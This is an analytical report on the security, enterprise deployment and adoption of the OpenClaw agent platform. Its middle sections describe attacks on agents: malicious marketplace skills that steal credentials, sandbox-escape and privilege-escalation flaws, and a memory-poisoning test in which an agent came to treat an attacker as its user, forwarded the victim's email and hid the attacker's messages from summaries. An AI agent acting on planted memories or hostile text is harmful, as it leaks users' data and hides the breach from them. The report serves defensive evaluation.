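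Some of the later increase was real. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, found more than 40,000 installations in its first 24 hours of scanning. It normally sees exposure fall after a first scan as people fix their systems, but this time the count rose, passing 135,000 by 12 February, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026).

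The counts also differ because the researchers counted different things:

- **Installations or addresses.** SecurityScorecard's early total of 40,214 installations used only 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Counting addresses would have made the problem look 29% smaller.
- **A day or a period.** Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 installations seen between 27 January and 8 February. A total of this kind can include some that had already gone offline.
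- **The way of recognising OpenClaw.** Censys searched for page titles with the project's two earlier names, so it would have missed any page that already showed the new one. According to CyberDesserts, some scanners recognise only programs that announce their name, while others look for technical traits, and the results can differ by a factor of 1,000.

CyberDesserts used Censys data to count 63,070 installations on 31 March and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% since February. This conclusion is doubtful because the February figure came from a different scanner, SecurityScorecard's. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, cites a figure of more than 500,000 for late March. In May, Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) gave about 65,000 from the search engine Shodan and about 180,000 from its competitor ZoomEye. Since counts from different scanners can vary this much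 in the same month, comparing one scanner's February count with another's March count is weak evidence of a trend.

Researchers also disagreed about why so many installations were exposed. Techzine reported SecurityScorecard's complaint that OpenClaw listened on every network connection by default, but Censys and OpenClaw's own documentation describe a default that accepts only local connections. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to faulty Docker setups, cloud hosting and users' own choices, which could explain how it happened despite a local default.

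### Harmful skills in the marketplace

A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a new task. People share skills for OpenClaw on a marketplace called ClawHub. In February, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to the software security company Snyk (2026). Once a user installs a harmful skill, it can act through the accounts the agent is signed in to, as the security research group Unit 42 explains.

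Two widely circulated figures date from early February. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported that 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious. Snyk's scan found at least one security weakness in 36% of the skills it covered, including many not designed to do harm.

| Scan | Skills checked | What the scan counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 | 12% |
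| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious skills | 824 | Under 8% |
| Snyk, early February | 3,984 | Any security issue | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Snyk, early February | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Snyk, early February | 3,984 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 | 1.9% |

Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills it found to a single campaign. These skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarisers, and led users to install programs that stole passwords and other data. Between Koi's two scans, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but the marketplace grew faster, so their share fell.

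Snyk's 36% could include a skill just because it reads web pages written by strangers. Reading those pages creates an opening for prompt injection, but it may also be the skill's whole purpose. Snyk's headline made the figure sound worse by announcing prompt injection in 36% of skills, although its own table puts prompt injection at 2.6% of skills on ClawHub. CyberDesserts later repeated the 36% figure from the headline.

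Snyk's post contains another doubtful number. It reports that 10.9% of ClawHub's skills have passwords or keys written directly into them, but *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* gives 0.7% for what appears to be the same scan. The post also gives 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so somebody may have copied that number into the wrong row.

Snyk's count of 76 malicious skills is a minimum, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that they missed some by working from a saved copy of the marketplace. Koi's 12% is therefore the better estimate of how much of ClawHub was malicious in the first days of February. Koi sells security products, but it published the names of all 341 skills, so others could check them.

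### Flaws in the software

In late January, OpenClaw fixed a security flaw, CVE-2026-25253. If a user opened a malicious web page, an attacker could steal the user's Gateway token and take control of the Gateway. Keeping the Gateway off the internet apparently didn't prevent this, because the connection came from the user's browser. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the public disclosure to 3 February and mentions no confirmed widespread attacks.

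Version 2026.1.29 fixed this flaw and two others, one that let attackers run commands through the Mac app and one that let them escape the Docker sandbox. But most of the installations researchers could see were still running older versions, according to Techzine.

Cyera, a data security company, found four more flaws and reported them to OpenClaw in April. OpenClaw fixed them that month, in version 2026.4.22 according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*. Cyera published the flaws on 15 May as "Claw Chain". An attacker could combine them to read files outside the sandbox, steal passwords and keys, gain the owner's level of control and leave a permanent way back in.

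Cyera rated the worst flaw 9.6 out of 10, though The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) also lists a score of 6.3 for it. The attack can start only after a malicious plugin or a manipulated agent is running code inside the sandbox. Two of the flaws were in OpenShell, a type of sandbox that OpenClaw does not use by default. Cyera's count of 65,000 to 180,000 exposed servers therefore does not measure how many an attacker could have taken over with Claw Chain.

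CVE-2026-44118, the flaw that gave away the owner's control, is the most worrying for a team. A program on the Gateway's machine with an ordinary valid credential could claim to be the owner, and OpenClaw didn't check that claim against the signed-in session. The program could then change the Gateway's settings and scheduled jobs. Tech Jacks Solutions mentions another flaw, CVE-2026-32922, that also let someone gain higher permissions. A careful design for a contractor's role would give little protection if the contractor could use a flaw like these to become an administrator.

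### Email attacks failed, but false memories worked

Patrick Walsh of IronCore Labs, a data security company, expected OpenClaw to be an easy target because of its reputation. Walsh had heard an investor describe giving an agent access to the email, calendars, video calls and documents of a firm with 20 employees. In early April, Walsh set up a test account to see whether an outsider could get private information out of such an agent by emailing it. The agent used ChatGPT 5.4 and summarised new messages every hour.

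Walsh reports in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* that the direct attacks failed. The agent described many of the emails as suspicious and left the user to decide about others. Walsh credited both the newer model and OpenClaw's labelling of outside text. The published attacks that Walsh had tried to reproduce used older, open-source or unspecified models.

A public challenge had a similar result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by email. Willison (2026) reported on 26 June that about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and none had succeeded. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against revealing credentials or obeying commands in emails. An ordinary user may not have written such rules.

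Walsh then noticed that the agent was saving statements from the hostile emails to its memory without its warnings, even when it had just called them suspicious. Over several days, false statements about who the attacker was became part of the agent's long-term memory, and it began to treat the attacker's messages as instructions from its user. Eventually it forwarded the victim's new email to the attacker and left the attacker's messages out of the hourly summaries, so the victim got no sign that anything was wrong.

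This was one test with one model, and Walsh had an advantage over a real attacker. When the agent first tried to send the emails and failed, Walsh worked out why by reading its logs, which an outsider couldn't have seen. But Walsh expects a company's agent to be easier to deceive than a personal one, because several employees might each receive one odd message and ignore it, while the agent would receive the same claim repeatedly.

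The strongest academic study, *Your Agent, Their Asset* (April 2026), points to the same weakness. It tested 12 attack scenarios on a live OpenClaw installation with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It divides what an agent keeps between conversations into capability, identity and knowledge. Without tampering, the attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time on average. Corrupting any one of the three raised the average to between 64% and 74%. Even the most resistant model became more than three times as vulnerable.

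The 24.6% is an average over four models and many kinds of attack, so it doesn't contradict the failed email attacks, even though Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the models. The researchers chose the 12 scenarios, so none of these percentages estimates how often real attackers succeed. Comparing a clean agent with a corrupted one is more informative, because the success rate rose by a large amount whichever part they corrupted. They concluded that the weakness lies in the agent's design and that better models alone won't remove it.

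*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026) also examines hidden additions to an agent's memory, using simulated emails. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks (55.1%) succeeded, but this figure is for QClaw, one of the variants, and not for OpenClaw itself.

Most of this research covers one type of attack or one part of the system at a time, according to the survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). Companies have less evidence about what happens over months of normal use, as skills, memories and permissions accumulate.

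### What version 2.0 changes

Version 2.0 expanded OpenClaw's sandboxing, permissions, approvals, secrets handling and auditing. Franzen judged that OpenClaw could increasingly meet companies' concerns about security and isolation, but not necessarily with its default settings. The new measures address some of the earlier problems more fully than others.

| Problem | What version 2.0 offers | What remains |
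|---|---|---|
| Gateways on the internet without a sign-in | Setup stops a network installation that has no authentication | Attackers can still find a Gateway that has a sign-in and look for flaws in it |
| An agent that acts before its user agrees | Permission levels for each session, and approval requests in the conversation | By default, commands don't need approval |
| Harmful skills and prompt injection | Stronger sandboxing | The sandbox is off by default |
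| Staff with too much access | Named roles, and administrator rights only after another administrator agrees | Somebody has to set up the roles, and the agent keeps its own access |
| Theft of passwords and keys | New handling of secrets | Commands outside a sandbox can probably still reach some credentials |
| Actions that are hard to trace | Audit records, and tool calls shown beside their results | Records help after the damage, and only if somebody reads them |
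| False memories | Incognito sessions, which skip automatic memory | Incognito is off by default, and tools can still write files |

The setup check is the most convincing of these because it protects people who never open the settings. According to Pogorelec, setup stops before changing anything. The check directly addresses one cause of the exposed installations, but it can't help people who keep running an old version.

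The permission levels, by contrast, could have helped Yue only if someone had chosen a stricter one before the agent started.

Incognito sessions are only partly private. The conversation disappears when the Gateway restarts, but the model's provider still receives every message, and whoever runs the Gateway can watch the work live. These sessions are also a poor defense against false memories, because a user would have to know in advance which conversations will contain hostile text. Walsh recommended marking summaries of untrusted text as untrusted and asking the user to confirm new memories. Command approvals don't replace these measures, because an employee might approve a command that looks reasonable without knowing that an attacker supplied the agent's reason for running it.

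Version 2.0 also added a small risk. Pogorelec noted that the Control UI keeps part of the transcript unencrypted in the user's browser profile so that it starts faster. On a shared office computer, another person might be able to read it.

All the exposure counts, marketplace scans and attack tests above date from before 30 August. They help explain why companies were cautious, but they don't measure the current version. To show how much version 2.0 has improved, researchers would have to repeat the scans and attacks on it, preferably with both the default and the stricter settings.

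The February restrictions would still serve a purpose even after a good result. Version 2.0 gives administrators more control over a Gateway that the company runs, but it doesn't stop an employee from installing a private copy and connecting it to the company's email. CyberDesserts points out that a company may not find such a copy if it runs on the employee's own cloud account, because security teams usually scan only the company's registered addresses. A company could therefore reasonably approve one well-configured Gateway and continue to forbid all others.

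## What has OpenClaw built for companies that need separation between teams?

OpenClaw offers two things to companies whose teams must not see each other's data. Fleet is an experimental tool that runs a separate Gateway for each team on one computer. OpenClaw Enterprise is a larger platform for managing agents across an organisation. The project announced it on 29 September 2026 and so far recommends it only for internal pilots.

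Version 2.0 doesn't itself separate teams, because it treats everyone on a Gateway as one team whose members trust each other. A company may have hundreds of people, including lawyers with confidential files and contractors who also work for its competitors.

### From one shared Gateway to one workspace per person

A company could put all its staff on one Gateway, give each team its own, or give every person an isolated workspace.

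| | One shared Gateway | One Gateway per team | One workspace per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps people apart | Roles, sharing settings and limits on the agent's tools | Separate containers or machines | Separate containers, storage and keys |
| Who may still reach your data | By default, anyone who can direct the agent | Your own team, and whoever runs the computer | Whoever runs the platform |
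| What the company pays for | One installation | One full installation per team | One workspace per active person, if idle ones shut down |
| Working together | Shared sessions for everyone | Shared sessions within each team | Files and chat messages |

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* recommends a separate Gateway, called a cell, for each tenant when people don't trust each other. A cell is a complete copy of OpenClaw in a locked-down container, with its own transcripts, credentials, files, chat accounts and access token. Fleet creates, starts, stops, upgrades and removes cells. When an administrator removes a cell, Fleet keeps its data unless also told to delete the data.

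Fleet limits how much memory and processor time each cell can use, so a runaway job in engineering shouldn't bring down the legal team's agent. Each cell also has its own network, which prevents it from connecting directly to another team's container. But by default every cell can reach the whole internet, so a lawyer's agent that follows hidden instructions in a document could still send the firm's contracts to a stranger.

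Administrators who run the cells with Podman, an alternative to Docker, can block outgoing connections with one setting. With Docker they have to write firewall rules, because the equivalent setting would also make the Gateway unreachable. Blocking all outgoing connections would presumably stop the Gateway from calling an outside model provider, so most teams would need rules that allow a few approved addresses.

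Cells protect the teams from each other but not from the administrator who runs the computer. The administrator can read the files in every cell, see the access tokens and enter the containers, so OpenClaw says every tenant has to trust that person. It considers ordinary containers suitable for tenants who trust the administrator, and suggests stronger containers or small virtual machines for riskier work. Hostile tenants, or tenants who don't trust the same administrator, need separate machines.

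Fleet can manage cells only on the computer where it runs. It has no self-service portal, no billing and no way for several cells to share one chat account. OpenClaw warns that Fleet's commands may change between releases without notice, so relying on them for a company's routine administration is risky.

Of the three designs, the one that the United Nations University (UNU) built before version 2.0 divides users most finely, giving each person a separate workspace. According to UNU's *Multi-User OpenClaw*, people sign in with a Google, Microsoft or company account and get their workspace within about a minute. The platform writes a configuration file for each person and leaves OpenClaw's code unchanged, so UNU can install a new version without redoing its own work. If someone alters the security settings, the platform detects the change and reverses it.

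UNU runs 93 automated tests to check that people's data stays separate. Such tests are good at catching the return of known leaks, but they are weaker evidence against leaks nobody has thought of. UNU recommends the design for employees on trusted infrastructure and advises stronger isolation for strangers on the public internet.

As of April 2026, UNU had 300 to 400 registered users and paid less than $450 a month for infrastructure, or about $1.10 to $1.50 per user. It kept costs low by shutting down each workspace after 30 minutes without activity. A small scheduler wakes a workspace three minutes before its next automated job, so a daily report still arrives on time. Five to seven rented machines were enough for all users.

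A company would need to check how much its staff would use the agent before budgeting from that figure. Most of UNU's users were idle at any given moment, and a company whose 400 employees used their agents all day would need many more machines. The $450 also probably leaves out much of the cost of the models, because the default models ran on UNU's own Apple hardware and people who wanted other models supplied their own keys.

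Working together is also harder. In one of UNU's examples, a colleague asks someone else's agent a question in Slack, and the agent answers from its owner's files. Neither person sees the other's conversations with the agent. This works for a quick question about yesterday's report, but the colleague can't follow the work or take it over as they could in a shared session. Letting colleagues ask questions this way also weakens the separation a little, because the agent can answer from anything in its owner's workspace.

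For most companies, a Gateway per team is probably the best compromise. Teammates benefit most from shared sessions, and they usually have access to the same files already. A workspace per person makes more sense for students or employees who are only trying the agent out.

### RFC 0027, a design for many teams

OpenClaw says companies with cells on several machines need a separate control plane, the layer that decides what runs where and who may change it. RFC 0027 is a design for one. An RFC ("request for comments") is a proposal that developers discuss before they build something.

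The project had accepted the proposal by 28 August, two days before version 2.0, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Is Going Enterprise (RFC 27) + Redis Agent File System* (2026). This source is an AI-generated summary of an article by Raphael De Lio, so its details are less certain than those in OpenClaw's own documentation.

The design is meant for thousands of users and runs on Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages containers across many machines. Its main parts are:

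- **The controller.** All tenants share this management layer, which checks requests and coordinates the deployment of agents.
- **The namespace.** This marks off one tenant, usually a customer or a team. Each namespace has its own Gateway and a matching section of the Kubernetes system.
- **The agent revision.** This is a fixed version of an agent. Nobody can edit it after it has been created.
- **The workload identity.** A running agent has an identity of its own, separate from that of the person who deployed it.

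Suppose Ben sets up an agent for the legal team that compares new contracts with the company's standard terms. The controller must verify that the request comes from Ben, then separately check whether he may deploy agents in the legal namespace. It creates the running agent only if both checks pass. The company's existing sign-in system verifies Ben's identity, and its existing password store controls the agent's secrets.

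If the contract agent ran under Ben's identity, it could read the source code Ben can read, although it needs only contracts. It might also stop working when he left the company. With its own identity, it can have access to the contracts and nothing else. Installing the agent doesn't have to give Ben access to the contracts, either. But anyone who directs the agent can use all its access.

Revisions are fixed, so Ben has to create a new one to change the agent. If the agent approves a bad contract in October, the company can look up exactly which revision was running. The same revision can still give different answers to the same question, or follow a hostile instruction in a contract.

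An attacker who took over the shared controller could probably affect every tenant. If different people manage separate Gateways instead, an attacker who breaks into one gets only that team's data. A company would therefore have to protect the controller more carefully than any single Gateway.

De Lio's article also describes a prototype that stores people's files outside the containers where the agents run. When an agent is idle, Kubernetes can give its computing power to someone else, and the files are still there when the owner returns. UNU's platform already did something similar with its own storage.

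### OpenClaw Enterprise

In late August, OpenClaw wrote "There is no enterprise edition" and presented configuration as the only difference between a personal assistant and a hardened team deployment. A month later it announced OpenClaw Enterprise. The new platform is a free project with its own code, not a paid version of OpenClaw, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to. But by then the project had clearly accepted that some organisations needed more than different settings.

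The reason, according to *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), is that few organisations had deployed continuously running agents almost a year after OpenClaw's launch. Lin writes that "the default stance of IT in most organizations is to ban" platforms like OpenClaw, and that organisations ask for stronger common standards of security and governance. Lin bases this on feedback to the project, not a survey, so "most" may be too strong. The admission is notable because it comes from OpenClaw's own blog, though it also helps make the case for the new product.

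OpenClaw Enterprise is a multi-tenant control plane that records and governs what happens to an agent from its creation onwards. Lin says it combines firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work with sandboxing, detailed permissions and reviews by a language model. The boundaries matter most because a clever enough text might manipulate the reviewing model as well as the agent.

The announcement doesn't mention RFC 0027, but the platform may well implement it, since they have a lot in common, including the control plane, the tenants and Kubernetes. Until the project confirms this, a company shouldn't assume that the platform has every part of the RFC, such as the fixed revisions.

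According to Goodtech's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026), the platform keeps a permanent log of every tool call, decision and outside interaction. Auditors would like that, but the log of a legal team's agent would contain confidential material. The company would have to restrict access to the log as strictly as access to the team's contracts.

Companies can replace the model, the harness and the sandbox with other products or their own. A bank could, for instance, use a model on its own servers and a sandbox its security staff have already approved, then change the model a year later without rebuilding the rest. Swapping parts could also make security harder to assess, because a test of one combination is weak evidence about another. A company that replaces the sandbox has to repeat the tests that depended on it.

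The platform runs on Docker Compose, which starts a group of containers on one computer, for local development, and on Kubernetes for deployment inside a company. Either way, the company needs staff who can run the platform on its own infrastructure. A firm that has never used Kubernetes would find a few separate Gateways much easier to manage.

### What Red Hat and NVIDIA contribute

OpenAI began developing OpenClaw Enterprise, then donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. The foundation now develops it with NVIDIA and Red Hat, which sells business versions of open-source software.

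Red Hat's *Friday Five* (2026) reports that Sally O'Malley, a Red Hat engineer and OpenClaw maintainer, released a tool called Tank OS in the spring to make OpenClaw agents safer to deploy. Red Hat says she now leads its work on OpenClaw and OpenShell.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandboxing program, controls how agents run, what they can access and which model receives their requests, according to Red Hat. NVIDIA first combined it with OpenClaw in NemoClaw, which it developed with Steinberger and security experts, according to Fierce Network. In late October, *Red Hat introduces sandbox for OpenClaw agents* (Hof, 2026) reported that Red Hat was building OpenShell into its own AI platform.

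NVIDIA then gave up sole control of OpenShell. Barkley (2026) announced on 10 November, in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, that the company was donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit that also looks after Kubernetes. OpenShell joins as a "Sandbox project", the foundation's term for an early-stage project, which is unrelated to sandboxing agents. Barkley says that hundreds of organisations have used OpenShell, but not how many use it with OpenClaw.

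NVIDIA and Google are also connecting OpenShell to Agent Substrate, a Google-led project that suspends idle agents on Kubernetes and resumes them later. If this works with OpenClaw Enterprise, large companies could save money much as UNU did, without writing the software themselves. Barkley doesn't mention OpenClaw Enterprise, so this is only a possibility.

### Is it ready?

When Lin announced OpenClaw Enterprise, it was ready for internal pilots, and version 1.0 was due later that year. Goodtech reported that the foundation wanted companies' security teams to test the protections before version 1.0 came out. The project had apparently not released it by early December 2026.

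Lin names two pilot users, Red Hat and OpenAI, and both helped build the platform. Lin quotes RJ Marsan, an engineer at OpenAI, on an internal agent called Androidclaw, which has access to the team's code, logs and chat channels. When someone reports a bug, Androidclaw can find the cause, write a fix, publish it with video evidence and merge it into the product.

Press coverage slightly overstated this. Goodtech wrote that Androidclaw finds the root cause of a failure in production within a few dozen seconds. In Marsan's account, the agent took 30 seconds to reply with a link to an incident report after somebody noticed a missing tab.

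Androidclaw is a good example of why a company might want such an agent. It's much weaker evidence that the platform can keep teams apart, because Marsan describes one team's agent with very broad access. Showing that separation works would require a pilot with several tenants, in which someone with access to one tenant's data tried to reach another's. Neither Lin nor Goodtech reports such a test.

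### A firm with lawyers, engineers and contractors

Suppose Ana's shop has grown into a firm of 100 people, with ten lawyers, 70 engineers and 20 contractors from two rival agencies. The firm wants all of them to have an agent, but the lawyers' files are confidential and neither agency may see the other's work.

With the software available in December 2026, the firm could run four Gateways: one for the lawyers, one for the engineers and one for each agency.

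| | Lawyers | Engineers | Each agency's contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the Gateway runs | Its own machine, with its own administrator | A container on the firm's main server | A separate container on the same server |
| What the group shares | Contracts, legal advice and sessions about them | Source code, error logs and sessions | The code for its project, and its own sessions |
| What its agent can't reach | Source code and the contractors' work | Legal files and the contractors' sessions | Legal files, other code and the other agency's work |
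| Chat accounts and model keys | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| Internet access | Approved addresses only | Wider access, but no confidential files on the Gateway | Approved addresses only |

The lawyers get a separate machine because the administrator of the main server could otherwise read their files. The engineers and the agencies can share that server if they all trust its administrator. Fleet can manage the three containers on the shared server, but someone has to manage the lawyers' machine separately.

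Each group can use shared sessions among its own members. But if one lawyer is handling a complaint about another, that work shouldn't be on the lawyers' shared Gateway.

Separate Gateways are less convenient when the groups need to work together. Dana, who works for one of the agencies, finishes a change to the checkout page, and her agent publishes it on GitHub for Ben to review. Ben can see the code but not the session behind it, so work passed between Gateways still has the handover problem that shared sessions were meant to solve.

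Dana could write a short summary of what she tried, which would be enough for most changes. If she and Ben work together every day, the firm could create a fifth Gateway for their project, holding only the checkout code, and both of them could use its sessions freely. The firm might do better to divide more of its Gateways by project rather than by department, because people who work together often belong to different departments.

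Ben may also have a legal question, such as whether the shop can use some open-source code. He sends it to one of the lawyers, who asks the legal team's agent, checks the answer and replies. This takes longer than if Ben asked the agent himself, but a lawyer sees each answer before it leaves the legal team, and Ben can't instruct an agent that has access to every contract.

With OpenClaw Enterprise, the firm could instead create a tenant for each group and manage them all from one control plane. The lawyers might still want separate infrastructure if they don't trust the people who run that control plane. The firm can manage four Gateways by hand, so it has little reason to move its confidential work to an unfinished platform. It could try OpenClaw Enterprise with the engineers first, using code that would do little harm if it leaked.

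A company with 40 teams would have more to gain. Its administrators would otherwise have to update 40 Gateways, and forgetting one could leave a team with a known security flaw.

### Who stands behind it?

Before a company puts its legal work into such a system, it will want to know who controls the project and whom to call when something breaks.

According to OpenClaw, the OpenClaw Foundation has more than thirty sponsors, including OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Atlassian and Tencent. The foundation says it has "sponsors rather than owners" and wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", favouring no company. It has also set up a council on enterprise deployment.

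One reason Red Hat gives for supporting a foundation is that people worry a single company behind a popular project might suddenly change the licence or move free features into a paid version. A later licence change wouldn't affect code already published under the MIT licence. Red Hat calls itself a founding member of the foundation, while Watt (2026), in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*, uses "sponsors" for what seems to be the same role.

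The claim of neutrality is strongest for the software. A company can choose its own model and sandbox, keep the system on its own machines, and stop using it without anyone's permission, which is more freedom than most commercial products offer.

The project's leadership is harder to call neutral. OpenAI employs Steinberger, helps fund the foundation and started OpenClaw Enterprise. None of this shows that OpenAI has used its position to harm a competitor. But if Anthropic and OpenAI wanted incompatible changes, the person deciding between them might be an OpenAI employee. A company that depends on Claude or Gemini should test OpenClaw Enterprise with that model before committing to it, since the pilot Lin describes in most detail is at OpenAI.

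Companies run OpenClaw Enterprise themselves, and Lin says it will always be free. The announcement invites them to help develop it but doesn't offer a support contract, so a company with a serious problem at night may have to rely on its own engineers.

Red Hat is the most likely source of paid help. It plans to bring its work on OpenClaw into its commercial AI products. It already explains how to run OpenClaw on its platform, which adds access control, records of tool calls and limits on outside services without changing the agent. But it calls OpenClaw "just the example" and says the approach works for any agent, so a Red Hat contract might cover the platform around OpenClaw but not a fault in OpenClaw itself. A company should find out in writing whether the contract covers such faults and how quickly Red Hat would deliver a security fix.

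## Are teams adopting shared agents, and do they work better with them?

There is little public evidence that companies regularly use OpenClaw's shared sessions. The only detailed account comes from the team that builds OpenClaw, and several things besides sharing could explain why that team produced so much. Researchers have tested parts of the idea, mostly with simulated users. Their results suggest that handovers take less work when the agent's context is passed on, but that adding people to a session can make the work worse if they haven't agreed who checks what.

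### Interest, installation and regular use

The evidence that public interest has fallen since March comes from Google searches. The chart Franzen links to covers only the United States, and it measures curiosity better than use. People search for a product when they first hear about it, and a company that has run it for months has less reason to, so searches could fall while use grows.

Installation counts are more relevant to a company, but the researchers who scanned the internet for exposed Gateways couldn't see the ones companies kept private or easily tell a busy Gateway from an abandoned test. Version 2.0 had hundreds of contributors, which shows that many programmers care about the project, but a programmer can fix a bug in OpenClaw even if their employer doesn't use it.

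Most of the evidence about regular use is anecdotal. In April, a user called misterchocolat asked on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who was using OpenClaw. The question drew 120 comments within seven hours. Many were sceptical, and the uses discussed included recording family history. When version 2.0 came out, the highest-voted comment was from someone asking who was still using it, according to TechSpot. The votes show that readers shared the doubt, but they don't measure how many people had stopped using OpenClaw.

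TechSpot also reports that the remaining users have OpenClaw watch their inbox and message them when something matters, scan their home network on a schedule, compare flights and tidy their media library. None of these jobs requires a second person in the session, so even committed users may have no reason to try the main new feature.

TechSpot attributes the decline to rivals copying the idea and most people moving to agents inside apps they already pay for, but it gives no figures. It also reports that Reddit threads regularly point newcomers to Hermes Agent, a self-hosted alternative from the AI company Nous Research, though this doesn't show how many OpenClaw users have switched. One likely reason to switch is reliability, since users complained through July that the Gateway failed to start after updates. When a team shares a Gateway, that failure stops everyone's work.

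The companies Lin named as pilot users, Red Hat and OpenAI, were testing OpenClaw Enterprise, so neither is a clear example of a company using version 2.0's shared sessions. No other company appears to have publicly described using them by early December 2026. Some may use them without saying so, because anyone can install OpenClaw without telling the project. Nobody seems to have published the number of Gateways on which at least two people write in the same session each week, which would be a useful figure.

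### What else a team could use

Teams have other ways to share an agent's work, which differ mainly in whether colleagues can direct the agent or only read along.

| | What a colleague can do | Where the work runs | Who holds the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Read, suggest or steer | The Gateway's machine, a paired device or a rented machine | Mainly the team's Gateway |
| Claude Code, cloud session | Read, through a shared link | Anthropic's machines | Anthropic, for access to GitHub |
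| Claude Code, self-hosted environment | Read, through a shared link | The company's machines | The company, for access to its code |
| Warp | Read or steer, if the sharer allows it | The sharer's machine, or the cloud for cloud agents | Presumably the sharer, for a local session |
| Hermes Agent | Unclear | Wherever the team installs it | Presumably the team |

Claude Code's cloud sessions keep running after the user closes their laptop, and the user can steer them from any device. If Ana shares a session with Chen, he gets a link that lets him read it, according to Anthropic. To continue the session in a terminal, he would have to sign in to Ana's account. Chen could read about the two failed repairs, but he would apparently have to start his own session and explain them to his agent.

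In August 2026, Anthropic added self-hosted environments as a public beta for its business plans. These run sessions inside the company's network, where they can reach internal services, but don't change who can steer them. Remote Control lets people direct a session on their own computer from their phone or browser. Anthropic says that when it connects automatically, the session appears only in that person's account and nobody else gets access. Anthropic also offers Claude Tag, an assistant that an organisation manages in Slack. Colleagues could presumably all address it in the same channel, which may be the closest Anthropic comes to a shared agent.

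Warp, a terminal program for developers, is closer to OpenClaw. Warp's *Agent Session Sharing* describes live sessions that colleagues can watch and steer from the app, a browser or a phone, including sessions with other companies' agents. Warp says several people can send the agent requests and run commands at the same time once the sharer approves them. In a local session, those commands presumably run on the sharer's computer with the sharer's access, so an approved colleague could do much of what the sharer can.

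OpenClaw differs from other products that offer joint steering by letting a team choose its own model and machines. Anthropic is stricter with GitHub credentials. In the cloud sessions it hosts, they never enter the machine that runs the agent's commands, whereas an OpenClaw worker can now receive the team's shared GitHub token during a turn. A team that only wants to show colleagues what an agent did has little reason to run a Gateway.

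### What could explain the OpenClaw team's output?

Steinberger claims that shared sessions changed how the team works, and the project's merge rate is consistent with that. The project merged about as many pull requests in the seven weeks before version 2.0 as in the previous 230 days, which is nearly five times as many per day.

The longer release cycle explains why the release was so large, but not why the daily rate rose. The longer cycle may have raised the rate a little, since a team that isn't publishing a version every other day has more time to write code. The average also exaggerates the change because it includes the first weeks, when the project was tiny. Comparing July and August with June would be fairer.

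Several other things changed over the same period:

- The team was growing, as OpenClaw acknowledges, and hundreds of people contributed for the first time. Most of those newcomers probably used their own agents and never touched the team's Gateway.
- Newer models may have written code that needed fewer corrections.
- The team rebuilt both the software's foundations and its process for releasing it.
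- The agents got more machines to work on. Steinberger credited "infinite compute" in the same sentence as multiplayer coding, so even he doesn't separate the two.

Changing the process may matter a great deal. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) cites an August 2026 McKinsey study in which 25% of organisations reported at least doubling their productivity with coding agents, while 30% reported that it fell. Those with the largest gains most often named redesigned workflows as a top reason. Because results vary this much, one team's success is weak evidence that another team will succeed.

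This team is also unusual because Steinberger was already very good at working with many agents in parallel before he had anyone to share a session with. Ververs and colleagues studied the writings of four expert early users of coding agents in 2025, including Steinberger, and describe him as working alone with his agents.

A company could separate these causes with an experiment. Suppose it has 200 similar bugs and randomly assigns 40 of them to each of five ways of working:

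| | Where the agent works | What the next developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Office computer | The code |
| Private, more machines | Rented machine | The code |
| Private, with notes | Office computer | The code and a written summary |
| Shared | Office computer | The session |
| Shared, more machines | Rented machine | The session |

Everyone uses the same model during the same weeks, and a second developer takes over every bug halfway through. The company records the hours people spent, the cost of the model and the machines, and the faults that appear in the following month. If the shared groups do better on both kinds of machine, sharing probably helped. If the groups with rented machines do better whether or not they share, the extra computing power helped. The group with notes shows whether a good summary would have been enough.

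The OpenClaw team could run this more easily than almost anyone, because the project merged over 300 pull requests a day during the summer and would have enough comparable work within a few weeks.

### What a handover saves

The project's most specific claim is that a shared session lets someone take over without losing what the agent has learned. KC and Budathoki (2026) tested something similar in *Handoff Debt*. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had another agent take over from each point. The second agent always received the unfinished code, and in some runs it also received the first agent's full log or notes about the work so far.

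With the full log, the second agent needed 57% to 59% fewer steps, depending on the model. With notes, it needed 20% to 46% fewer. It also solved more tasks, but this effect was smaller. The log raised the share solved by 6 to 15 percentage points, and for two of the three models, the gain from notes was too small to rule out chance.

The context helped most when the first agent had already seen a test fail and tried to repair the code, raising the share of solved tasks by up to 19 points for one model. Chen faces this situation when he inherits a bug after two failed repairs, so the experiment supports OpenClaw's reasoning fairly well.

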